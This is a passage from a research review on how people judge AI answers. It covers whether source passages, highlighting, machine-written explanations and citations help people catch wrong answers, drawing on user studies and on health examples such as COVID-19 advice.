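More text can also make people more confident without giving them better reason to be. In another part of their experiment, Qu and colleagues showed workers four-sentence passages one sentence at a time and asked how confident they were that the passage answered the question. With good passages, the typical rating rose from "might be an answer" to "confident" between the second and third sentences. The workers were usually right, but they only had to judge whether the passage answered the question well, and the instructions did not require them to verify any facts. Their confidence would presumably have grown in the same way if the passage had been false but on topic and well written.

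Clinicians also tended to choose longer answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26,804 choices between pairs of AI answers from more than 736 clinicians. They didn't know which model had written which answer. On the 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness predicted their choices slightly less well than length, clarity and completeness did. In 46% of comparisons, the clinician rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the one they rejected.

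That last figure sounds worse than it is, because most of these cases were ties. Clinicians rated the preferred answer as less safe only 4% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues also treat completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable because an answer that omits an important warning is dangerous. The results for length are more troubling, since long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (49.6% against 24.1%). Difficult cases probably call for longer answers, which would explain part of the gap, but a clinician who took length as a sign of quality would still have been badly misled. These were whole answers rather than source passages, so the finding applies to excerpts only by analogy.

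Even when people prefer short answers, those answers can leave out information they need. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect of telling a model that its user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items fell from 96% to 89%. The models cut optional details more heavily than critical ones.

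One small study of length did include wrong answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 reasoning puzzles, none about health, each with an AI's explanation and conclusion totalling 42 to 150 words. They estimated that people recognised a wrong answer 54% of the time when it was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. This fits the students' preference for a paragraph, but only seven of the 15 answers were wrong and each puzzle had an answer of only one length, so a couple of easily spotted errors among the medium-length answers could have produced the whole effect.

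## Does reading the passage help people catch wrong answers?

In most experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who saw a source passage caught more wrong answers than people who didn't. Those who saw the passage still accepted about a third to a half of the wrong answers. The passage helped most when it contained a fact that contradicted the answer, but passages about health often contain no such fact even when the answer is wrong. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used weaker systems than today's.

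### A sentence or a paragraph with the answer

In the largest experiment, González and colleagues paid people for accepting right answers and fined them for accepting wrong ones. They recruited 525 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them into seven groups of 75. Each worker judged 40 answers from an assistant called Norby. The questions were real Google searches with short factual answers, and a program had extracted Norby's answers from Wikipedia. Half the answers were wrong, so a worker who accepted everything would have been right 50% of the time.

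Five groups listened to Norby and two read its answers on a screen. One group heard only the answer, and another also heard how confident the system was, as in "I am 41 percent confident". The remaining five groups got the answer, the confidence figure, the title of the Wikipedia article and some text. The text was either the sentence containing the answer, a paragraph of about 100 words, or the researchers' one-sentence summary of that paragraph.

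| What workers got | How | Correct judgments | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 |
| Answer and confidence | Spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| Answer, confidence and paragraph | Spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 |
| Answer, confidence and summary | Spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 |
| Answer, confidence and sentence | Spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 |
| Answer, confidence and sentence | On screen | 74.7% | 10.4 |
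| Answer, confidence and paragraph | On screen | 77.6% | 16.1 |

Showing the paragraph on the screen worked best, though its lead over showing the sentence was not statistically significant. Workers who heard only the answer and the confidence figure accepted 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 32% with the sentence on the screen and 30% with the paragraph. Since half the answers were wrong, the figures also imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to 85% with the paragraph. The text therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more trusting or more suspicious.

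Hearing the sentence lowered listeners' acceptance of wrong answers to 34%, but neither the paragraph nor the summary lowered it significantly. Listeners can't skip ahead or go back to a phrase as readers can, so they have to hold everything in memory. Only 30% of those who heard the paragraph thought its length was right, compared with over 85% of those who read it. The summary took no longer to hear than the sentence, but it contained more information, and workers more often called it too long. People who ask a smart speaker about a medicine can probably use one plain sentence but not much more.

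No group saw the answer on a screen without source text, so the fall from 40% to 30% compares people who heard an answer with people who read one. A fairer comparison is between listeners who got the sentence and listeners who got only the confidence figure, where the fall was six points instead of ten. Every group that got source text also got the confidence figure, which alone had raised correct judgments by 11 points. A passage shown without that figure might help more, because readers would have nothing else to judge by, or less, because they would not see a low figure that could make them wary.

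González and colleagues removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place given in reply to a question about a date, which left errors that were harder to catch. But they also removed ambiguous questions and right answers that came with an irrelevant passage. This made the passage an unusually good guide, because workers could reject any answer it didn't support with little risk of rejecting a right one.

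### Plausible text and shared words

Workers tended to mistake the same wrong answers for correct ones, and these came from about 30% of the questions. One annotator reviewed them and found that two patterns explained nearly all of them.

In 60% to 65% of the cases, the passage made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, Norby answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence. The right answer was Saint William of Perth. The accompanying sentence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar, and didn't mention adoption. Given how the workers were paid, accepting an answer with a 37% chance of being right would lose them money on average. Many accepted it anyway, so a sentence that only showed that Anthony was a saint seems to have influenced them more than the low confidence Norby reported.

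In another 30% to 35%, the passage shared words with the question. Asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, Norby answered 30. According to the passage, 30 teams play "in the National League (NL) and American League (AL)", with 15 in each. The correct number was in the same sentence, but the wrong one was next to the words from the question. The machine reader had made the same mistake. This is worrying for any design that relies on people to check the machine, because if both tend to match words, people will be worst at catching the errors the machine is most likely to make.

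A worker only had to read to the end of the sentence to reject the baseball answer. Rejecting the Saint Anthony answer was harder because the worker had to notice that something was missing, and no word in the text drew attention to it.

### When the passage leaves out a necessary fact

Goyal and colleagues studied such gaps directly in 2023, using questions that can be answered only by combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*, and the system answered Alicia Vikander. The displayed passage showed that she was in the film but not that she is Swedish, so readers who didn't already know her nationality couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

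The 95 participants each judged ten answers, seven of them right. Those who saw only the first passage accepted 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they accepted far more than the text in front of them justified. They were also fairly confident, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. One participant noticed that a question was about two games and the article covered only one, but still marked "certain", reasoning that the AI was usually right.

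Adding the second passage cut acceptance of wrong answers by 14 percentage points, to 47%, and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. The size of that drop is uncertain. With about 24 people per group and three wrong answers each, it amounts to roughly ten judgments, and the result is right at the edge of the significance threshold Goyal and colleagues set. People who had everything they needed to refute the wrong answers still accepted nearly half of them.

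With the second passage, people's average confidence also rose, from 4.05 to 4.49 when they judged correctly and from 3.55 to 3.89 when they didn't. Goyal and colleagues present this as a serious drawback, although neither rise meets their significance threshold of p < 0.01 (the p-values were 0.08 and 0.03). For health questions, fewer patients would believe a wrong answer, but if the effect on confidence is real, those who did would be surer of it and perhaps less likely to ask a pharmacist.

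In another group, the second passage was sometimes useful and sometimes on topic but unhelpful. Participants accepted 93% of right answers when it was useful and 74% when it was unhelpful. For wrong answers, the figures were 53% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. An unhelpful passage therefore mainly made people doubt right answers. González and colleagues had removed these cases from their experiment, so a real system that sometimes shows the wrong paragraph would probably lead people to reject more right answers than their participants did.

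### Checking a number

A number alone gives the reader very little to check. In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022) built a system for questions such as how many songs John Lennon wrote for the Beatles. They had 500 people judge its answers to ten questions, and five of those answers were wrong.

People who saw just the number recognised only 28% of the wrong answers. With a snippet, a short extract from the source, they recognised 53%. They judged right answers correctly about as often without the snippet (73%) as with it (75%). The pattern was much the same in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, where the extra text also helped only with wrong answers.

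A snippet can help because it shows what the number is a count of. In one of the paper's examples, a search engine highlighted "22 songs" in reply to the question about Lennon, but the surrounding text was about songs by George Harrison. Other kinds of supporting information helped less. When the system listed examples of the things it had counted, people correctly judged 45% of the wrong numbers and only 63% of the right ones, perhaps because a few song titles can't show whether the total is 70 or 180. When it showed everything together, including related counts, they correctly judged 88% of the right numbers but only 45% of the wrong ones, fewer than with the snippet alone.

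These percentages are based on five wrong answers, so a single question where the snippet plainly contradicted the number could have raised the recognition rate by up to 20 points, which is most of the improvement. The result is consistent with the other experiments but adds only modest support.

### Highlighting the evidence

Highlighting the key sentences didn't help people catch wrong answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, where they accepted 46% of wrong answers with highlighting and 47% without. In González and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the workers who gave usable feedback on the on-screen paragraph asked for highlighting, which seems an obvious way to help people who miss a fact that is already on the screen.

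Pafla, Larson and Hancock tested several kinds of highlighting and written explanation in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024). They gave 136 people eight questions each, with a source text of about 150 words that contained the right answer. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. Across all versions of the display, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The text says that his son extended the title Khagan to him posthumously, and adds in brackets that he was also "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The system answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" and highlighted "posthumously declared". This is the same error as in the baseball example, but here the highlighting drew the reader's attention to the misleading words.

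The paper argues that helpful explanations can make people do worse when they support a wrong answer. Its example makes this plausible, but its experiment doesn't establish it. People judged 79% of answers correctly with no highlighting, 72% when other people had chosen the highlights, 72% when only the proposed answer was highlighted, and 81% with an automatic method whose highlights they rated as less helpful than the human ones. With about 15 people per version, these differences were not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

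The argument therefore rests on correlations. People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). But doing worse could also have led people to give higher ratings. Pafla and colleagues didn't tell participants which of their judgments were correct, so someone who missed all four wrong answers would have thought the AI was right every time and would naturally have rated it highly for trust and helpfulness.

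Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, provide better evidence that highlighting can do harm. They asked 63 students to check an AI's worked solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, with two minutes for each. Some students saw solutions with coloured highlights that linked each fact to its place in the question. These students accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% for those who saw no highlights, but they caught 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%. They also decided about 25% faster, which suggests that they took the highlights as a sign that the solution had already been checked.

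By the formula given earlier for the share of correct judgments, highlights like these raise the total only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect a net gain because models are usually right more often than wrong. A net gain may not be enough in medicine, where accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are rarely equally harmful. The highlights marked facts in the question rather than in a retrieved source, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, neither this experiment nor the two before it gives any reason to expect highlighted evidence to help people catch errors.

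### What the passage has to contain

The results suggest that a passage helps people catch a wrong answer when it contains something that refutes the answer and the reader notices it. The passage about baseball contained such a refutation, but readers often missed it. The sentence about Saint Anthony did not contradict the answer, so readers could at most have noticed that it did not support the answer either.

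Suppose that a share *c* of a system's wrong answers come with a passage that refutes them. If people accept a share *m* of those and a share *a* of the other wrong answers, the overall wrong-answer acceptance rate is:

W = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Goyal and colleagues' results give rough values of 47% for *m* and 61% for *a*. The researchers supplied the refuting passage every time, so *c* was 1 and W was 47%. If only three in ten wrong answers came with such a passage, W would be about 57%, and most of the benefit would be lost. These values come from one small experiment and would differ for other questions, but the benefit always shrinks as *c* does.

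The value of *c* may well be falling as systems improve. The machine readers of 2021 often copied the wrong phrase from a passage that contained the right one, and a careful person could see the mistake. Current language models make fewer errors of this kind. Their remaining errors are more likely to be undetectable from the passage, because the source is wrong or the decisive fact is somewhere else. If so, results from older systems overstate how much a passage helps people find the errors that remain.

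### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies don't repeat González and colleagues' comparison using a current system, but some are similar. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, notes that few studies have given users easy access to the evidence itself.

In that experiment, one group saw the AI's verdict on a claim, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could click to open, but no written explanation. González and colleagues' on-screen groups saw roughly the same thing. In this experiment's group, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they did somewhat worse on both counts than the workers who had read a paragraph about an easier question. The experiment had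 no group without documents for comparison.

Participants could either use a verdict or choose to "do more research", so these figures include some people who turned down a wrong verdict because they were unsure, without having found the error. Doing more research is often the best response to a health question anyway, since someone who doubts the answer and calls a pharmacist is protected even without knowing what was wrong.

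Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether the claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI altogether, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute time limit. This suggests that people with good evidence and plenty of time may form their own view instead of checking the AI's. The published figures therefore describe people who were steered towards the AI's verdict and had limited time.

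*To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 experiment on checking AI answers against PDF documents, found that retrieved passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks. It suggests that sending people to the whole document may work better for complex checks.

### How far the results carry over to health

In the experiments with Wikipedia passages, an answer counted as right if the passage supported it, so readers only had to make the first of the three checks described earlier. For a health answer, the other two checks matter as well.

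The results should apply best to copying errors. In covidAsk's result about cancer and COVID-19, for example, the phrase "patients with cancer" looked like an answer, but the full sentence was a warning that the evidence was insufficient. A patient who read the whole sentence could reject the answer. But the sentence shared its main words with the question, so many patients might still accept the answer, judging by the baseball example.

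The magnesium paragraph, by contrast, contains nothing that refutes the advice, so *c* is zero for the woman with kidney disease. The paragraph can't help her catch the error, however carefully she reads it, and it may make the answer more plausible in the same way as the sentence about Saint Anthony. A passage that covered kidney disease, or a warning from another source, could help.

González and colleagues explain their positive results by contrasting factual questions with judging whether a review is favourable. A single good passage can settle a factual question, but one favourable phrase can't settle a review's verdict, because the next phrase may be damning. This explanation also suggests a limit, because judging whether a treatment works is more like judging a review. The evidence can conflict, as it does on spinal manipulation for headaches. About a third of the workers who commented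 on the on-screen displays asked for more than one source, which would be sensible for health questions.

Patients may also find health passages more persuasive because medical papers are full of numbers. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and some participants relied on statistics instead, treating documents with numbers as more credible. A reader who takes "300 mg a day" and "within two weeks" as signs of careful research would trust the magnesium paragraph for the wrong reason.

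One recent experiment did use health questions and deliberately wrong answers. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 people use a search engine to answer questions such as whether traction helps low back pain. Two of the three groups saw an AI-written overview with the wrong answer above the search results. One of these two groups also had a chatbot that gave advice on checking sources but didn't answer the medical question. The chatbot did not significantly improve people's answers or lead them to explore the search results more. Bink and colleagues attributed this largely to people spending their time on the chat instead of the results, and to a bias towards positive information. The experiment didn't test whether showing a passage that refuted the overview right beside it would have helped.

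Even when a health search shows a snippet of the source page, the snippet may not contain what the reader needs. *The impact of snippet reliability on misinformation in online health search* found that snippets can convey a different view of a treatment from that of the page they come from. It proposed choosing snippets that summarise the page's view of whether the treatment works. In a user study, this did better than the usual method of selecting text that matches the query, but people still reported that about 20% of the improved snippets gave no view, and they misinterpreted another 20%.

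## Does a machine-written explanation work better than the passage itself?

Because reading a source passage takes effort, many systems offer a short explanation, written by a language model, of why an answer is right. In experiments on general knowledge, people who read explanations decided faster than people who read passages and were right about as often overall, but they accepted far more of the wrong answers. Explanations that criticise an answer may work better than ones that defend it, though the only test with health questions was small and didn't check whether the answers were medically true.

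### ChatGPT against Wikipedia

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person got 20 claims, half of them false. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranks fifth. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, so common sense was not much help.

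Si and colleagues split the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to each claim, averaging 188 words each. The researchers highlighted the claim's keywords and opened only the first paragraph by default, so people had to click to read the rest. A third group read a short explanation of whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) wrote from the same ten paragraphs.

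People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanations. The difference between the paragraphs and the explanations is negligible, but people needed 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only 1.01 minutes with the explanations. On these figures alone, the explanations are the better choice.

The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, which it did 78% of the time.

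| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They agreed with about 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. The exact figure is uncertain because each person saw only four or five wrong explanations.

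Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs. They said this even when the quotes or reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them think more carefully.

When readers did reject a wrong explanation, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT denied the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues.

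### Adding the passage, or the opposing case

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw the paragraphs next to the explanation judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation. The paper's introduction describes this as a significant reduction in over-reliance, but its own statistical test shows that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Showing both also saved no time, at 2.7 minutes per claim.

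Si and colleagues call the combination redundant, which seems slightly harsh. Given how often ChatGPT was right, the results imply that people given both judged about 77% of all claims correctly, a little better than with either kind of help alone. It is more worrying that people who had only the paragraphs got 54% right when ChatGPT was wrong. Seeing a wrong verdict next to the evidence may have led some people away from what the evidence showed. A system that answers health questions can't avoid this problem, because its users always see the answer.

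The last group read two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Compared with reading a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right. In both cases, the group's accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who read the paragraphs.

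For example, on the claim about Joe Torre, one explanation ranked him third and the other ranked him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Without the Wikipedia text, participants could not tell which figure ChatGPT had made up. They mostly went by which explanation was better argued, which in medicine could lead people to trust a well-written answer with weak evidence. In about a quarter of cases, both explanations reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side, and participants took the agreement as a clue to the right answer. They would lose that clue with a newer model that followed its instructions better.

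More recent results on showing an explanation together with the sources are more encouraging. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, two groups got a written explanation as well as the documents they could open. One group's explanation justified the AI's verdict, and the other's gave reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between the documents. The first group accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts and the second accepted 32%, compared with 36% for a group with no explanation. These differences could be due to chance.

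The explanations did make people less thorough. In the first group 57% opened all the documents, and in the second 55%, compared with 83% of those given no explanation. Still, some participants used the explanations to check the AI, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that participants often used the documents to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. An explanation may therefore be less dangerous when people can easily check the evidence, at least if they have been told to judge the AI.

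### The same answer with a passage or an explanation

Neither experiment compared an answer shown with a passage to the same answer shown with an explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in the PDF experiment mentioned earlier. They asked 162 people in the United States to check facts that an AI had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five facts to check, such as where the study took place and what it found. For one article, the correct main finding was that giving predators other food had cut their attacks on nests from 53% to 22%.

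The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used these for 30% of the answers. One group of 54 people received the full article as a PDF. A second received the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third received an explanation written by a small open language model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
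| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the rows above them. If *A* is the share of all answers accepted, *C* the share of correct judgments and *p* the share of answers that are right, then:

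W = ½ × [1 + (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

The results are approximate, but they agree with the researchers' own finding that people shown explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. People shown explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people shown paragraphs. This difference barely shows in overall accuracy, where the best and worst groups were only five points apart, a gap that was not statistically significant.

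The paragraphs had the opposite drawback, since people who read them rejected about 16% of the right answers. Three paragraphs can easily leave out something the reader needs, and participants may have preferred to reject answers they couldn't confirm. With medicines, rejecting a right answer is usually safer than accepting a wrong one, but not when the right answer is to go to hospital.

For short answers, such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people given paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Many health answers are also longer, with a recommendation, its conditions and its exceptions.

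Participants who read explanations gave a higher trust rating to the AI that had extracted the answers (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3 with paragraphs and 4.1 with the full article). But participants didn't rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article, so measuring only trust in the explanation would have missed this effect.

The experiment may overstate the danger of explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but had instructed the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The model sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, but participants mostly read justifications. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped them more. The result still seems a fair warning about chatbots that explain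 their own answers.

### Matching claims to evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of the same name that looks for gaps in an answer instead of arguing for it. The system splits the answer and the source papers into separate claims, and a language model pairs the claims that mean the same thing. The user sees which of the answer's claims have a match in the papers, along with the evidence for each. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear in red, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

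A single source passage can't show what the answer left out from elsewhere in the paper. In the magnesium example, the woman with kidney disease could in principle learn from a list of omissions that all the patients were healthy adults under fifty.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited two drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler display that showed the exact source text when they clicked a sentence.

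Trust and behaviour did not move together. Trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22 for the simpler display. But people kept just as much of the draft. The researchers measured this by counting the words that people added, removed or replaced:

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display, a difference that could be due to chance.

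Over half the participants complained about the time limit, which was about 20 minutes per draft. The system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and some thought the screen was cluttered. Someone using a phone while caring for a sick child would have even less time and a smaller screen.

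Counting edits is a poor way to detect over-reliance, though. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would change nothing and get the maximum over-reliance score. One participant made no edits but questioned the system to check its accuracy. The study also didn't record which claims in the drafts were wrong, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was deserved. Google's Gemini wrote the drafts, answered the questions and matched the claims, so it could have made the same misreading at each stage.

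### Critiques of official COVID-19 advice

One earlier experiment tested explanations with health questions. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, built FeedbackQA, a collection of COVID-19 questions with answers from the official websites of the World Health Organization and governments in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Each answer was a whole passage chosen by a search system. Online workers rated how well the passages answered the questions and gave their reasons, and the researchers trained a language model on about 9,000 of these ratings to write similar critiques.

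Li and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped by asking other workers to label the passages in 60 question-passage pairs as correct, partially correct or incorrect answers. Every worker saw the passage, but what else they saw depended on the condition. Two workers labelled the passages in each condition.

| Shown with the passage | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% |
| Machine-written summary | 74.2% |
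| Machine-written critique | 81.7% |
| Human-written critique | 88.3% |

One example suggests why critiques helped more than summaries. The question was about restrictions on travellers landing in the United States. The passage was also about flights to the United States, but it explained what happens when a passenger is ill. The machine-written critique pointed out this mismatch. The summary reported that a health agency was working with airlines to prevent illness, which gave no hint that the question was unanswered.

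Readers in González and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty with the sentence about Saint Anthony, which sounded relevant but didn't confirm the answer. Unlike the passage itself, a critique can draw attention to what the passage lacks, and the reader can then check the critique against the passage.

The result is still weak evidence. With two workers per condition, the gap between no explanation and the machine-written critique was 15 labels out of 120, and one careful pair of workers could have produced it. The human-written critiques also came from the same feedback as the ratings that counted as correct. They often opened with a verdict, such as that the passage did not answer the question, so a worker could score well by copying that verdict. Li and colleagues didn't report how well people did when the machine-written critique was wrong, the case in which Si and colleagues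 found the harm.

More importantly, the workers judged only whether the passage answered the question, not whether it was medically correct. When asked about wearing gloves in public, the system found a passage in which the World Health Organization advised against it, and the critique described this as a great answer because it was direct. The passage would have received the same label even if the advice had been outdated or wrong. Current models could probably write much better critiques than the 2022 model, but the newer experiments by Irons, Warren, Martin-Boyle and their colleagues didn't test them on health advice.

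### What health workers wanted from an explanation

In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared explanations in five formats, all written by GPT-3.5. Some of the questions came from PubMedQA, a collection of research questions with passages from medical papers. They recruited 44 health care workers for these questions.

The formats were:

- sentences quoted from the source, with pronouns and other unclear phrases explained
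- short quotes, each followed by what the model inferred from it
- a step-by-step procedure
- a series of smaller questions
- a tree of yes-or-no questions

The health workers rated the short quotes with inferences and the smaller questions highest for understanding and trust. When asked which qualities mattered most in an explanation, they chose quotes from the source and depth of reasoning.

But every answer they rated was correct, so the ratings don't show which format would help people reject wrong ones. GPT-3.5 also sometimes misquoted the source or added information that wasn't in it when it revised its explanations after criticism. Readers valued the quotes most, but they need the passage to check whether a quote is accurate.

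The format also affected the answers, because the model had to answer from its own explanation without looking at the passage again. On the medical questions, writing short quotes first barely raised its accuracy, from 69.3% with no explanation to 70.2%, while writing a tree first lowered it to 46.7%.

In another part of the study, health workers who had access to the correct answers criticised explanations that supported wrong ones. One question was whether a lack of vitamin D is related to osteochondritis dissecans, a joint disorder. According to the explanation, low vitamin D levels in patients with the disorder suggested that the deficiency played a role. A health worker objected that there was no comparison group, so low levels might be just as common in people without the disorder.

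The magnesium paper has the same flaw, and the explanation didn't mention it. The person who caught it worked in health care and already knew the answer was wrong, and a patient would probably have neither advantage.

### What the saved effort costs

An explanation saves the reader effort because the model has already picked out the facts and drawn a conclusion from them. But if the model misread the source, the explanation is likely to repeat the mistake, and the reader has nothing to compare it with. The passage was written by someone else, so its wording stays the same even if the model misreads it, and the reader can notice when the answer and the source disagree. The passage is still not completely independent, because the system chose which one to show.

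This protects people from misreadings but not from missing evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's explanations were right 80% of the time when the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim, and 68% of the time when they didn't. People who read the paragraphs themselves also did much worse when evidence was missing.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't help people verify the answer. Most of these results fit that argument. The COVID-19 critiques might be an exception because the critique of the passage about travellers made a specific point that a reader could confirm on the same screen.

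When an explanation comes without a passage, readers have little to go on except how it sounds. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which some explanations didn't reflect how the model had reached its answer. People who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with these explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Explanations can also discourage checking. Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when the AI explained its answer, and patients would often learn about an exception by asking one.

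Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how often the system is right. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people shown explanations accepted more of the right answers than people shown paragraphs (by about 14 percentage points), but also more of the wrong ones (by about 40 points). At those rates, explanations lead to more correct judgments only if the system is right more than about 74% of the time. Si and colleagues' figures give a threshold of about 70%.

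Many current systems would exceed that threshold on ordinary questions. For every 100 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, explanations would lead people to reject about 13 fewer right answers and accept two more wrong ones. For drug doses, the harm from those two errors could still outweigh the benefit.

Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when it is likely to be wrong. This would save effort where the risk is low, but it requires a good estimate of when the system is wrong, and the covidAsk team couldn't get one from their system's scores in 2020. A better score might catch many misreadings but could still miss the magnesium advice, because the system copied that correctly from the paper.

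## Do citations make people trust answers they should doubt?

Many people notice that an answer has a source but never read the source, so the citation can only be a signal that the answer has some backing. In two experiments from early 2024, both on general questions, adding citations raised people's trust slightly, and people mostly didn't react when a link was wrong. Neither experiment measured whether they accepted more wrong answers as a result. In medicine, the signal is fairly unreliable. In the most recent tests judged by experts, about three in ten citations from a typical system did not support the sentence they were attached to.

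### A number in brackets

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, and they rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

A program, not GPT-4, chose the citations by searching Google for the finished answer and attaching the top results. For some participants, it attached links from other people's questions instead. In both cases, each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over it.

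Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. The gain from having citations, about 0.4 points, is small, since individual ratings typically varied by more than two points. It is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

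Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random. They estimate that citations added 0.39 points, but that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13. They don't report testing whether that remaining gain could be due to chance.

Most of the 0.27-point loss is probably a chance difference between the people who got random links and those who got relevant ones. People moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. For the rest, a random link looked exactly like a relevant one and couldn't have lowered anyone's trust. Answers with random links that people did check averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. A drop of that size in one answer out of ten lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points. If the rest of the loss is due to chance, random links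 raised trust about as much as relevant ones among people who didn't look.

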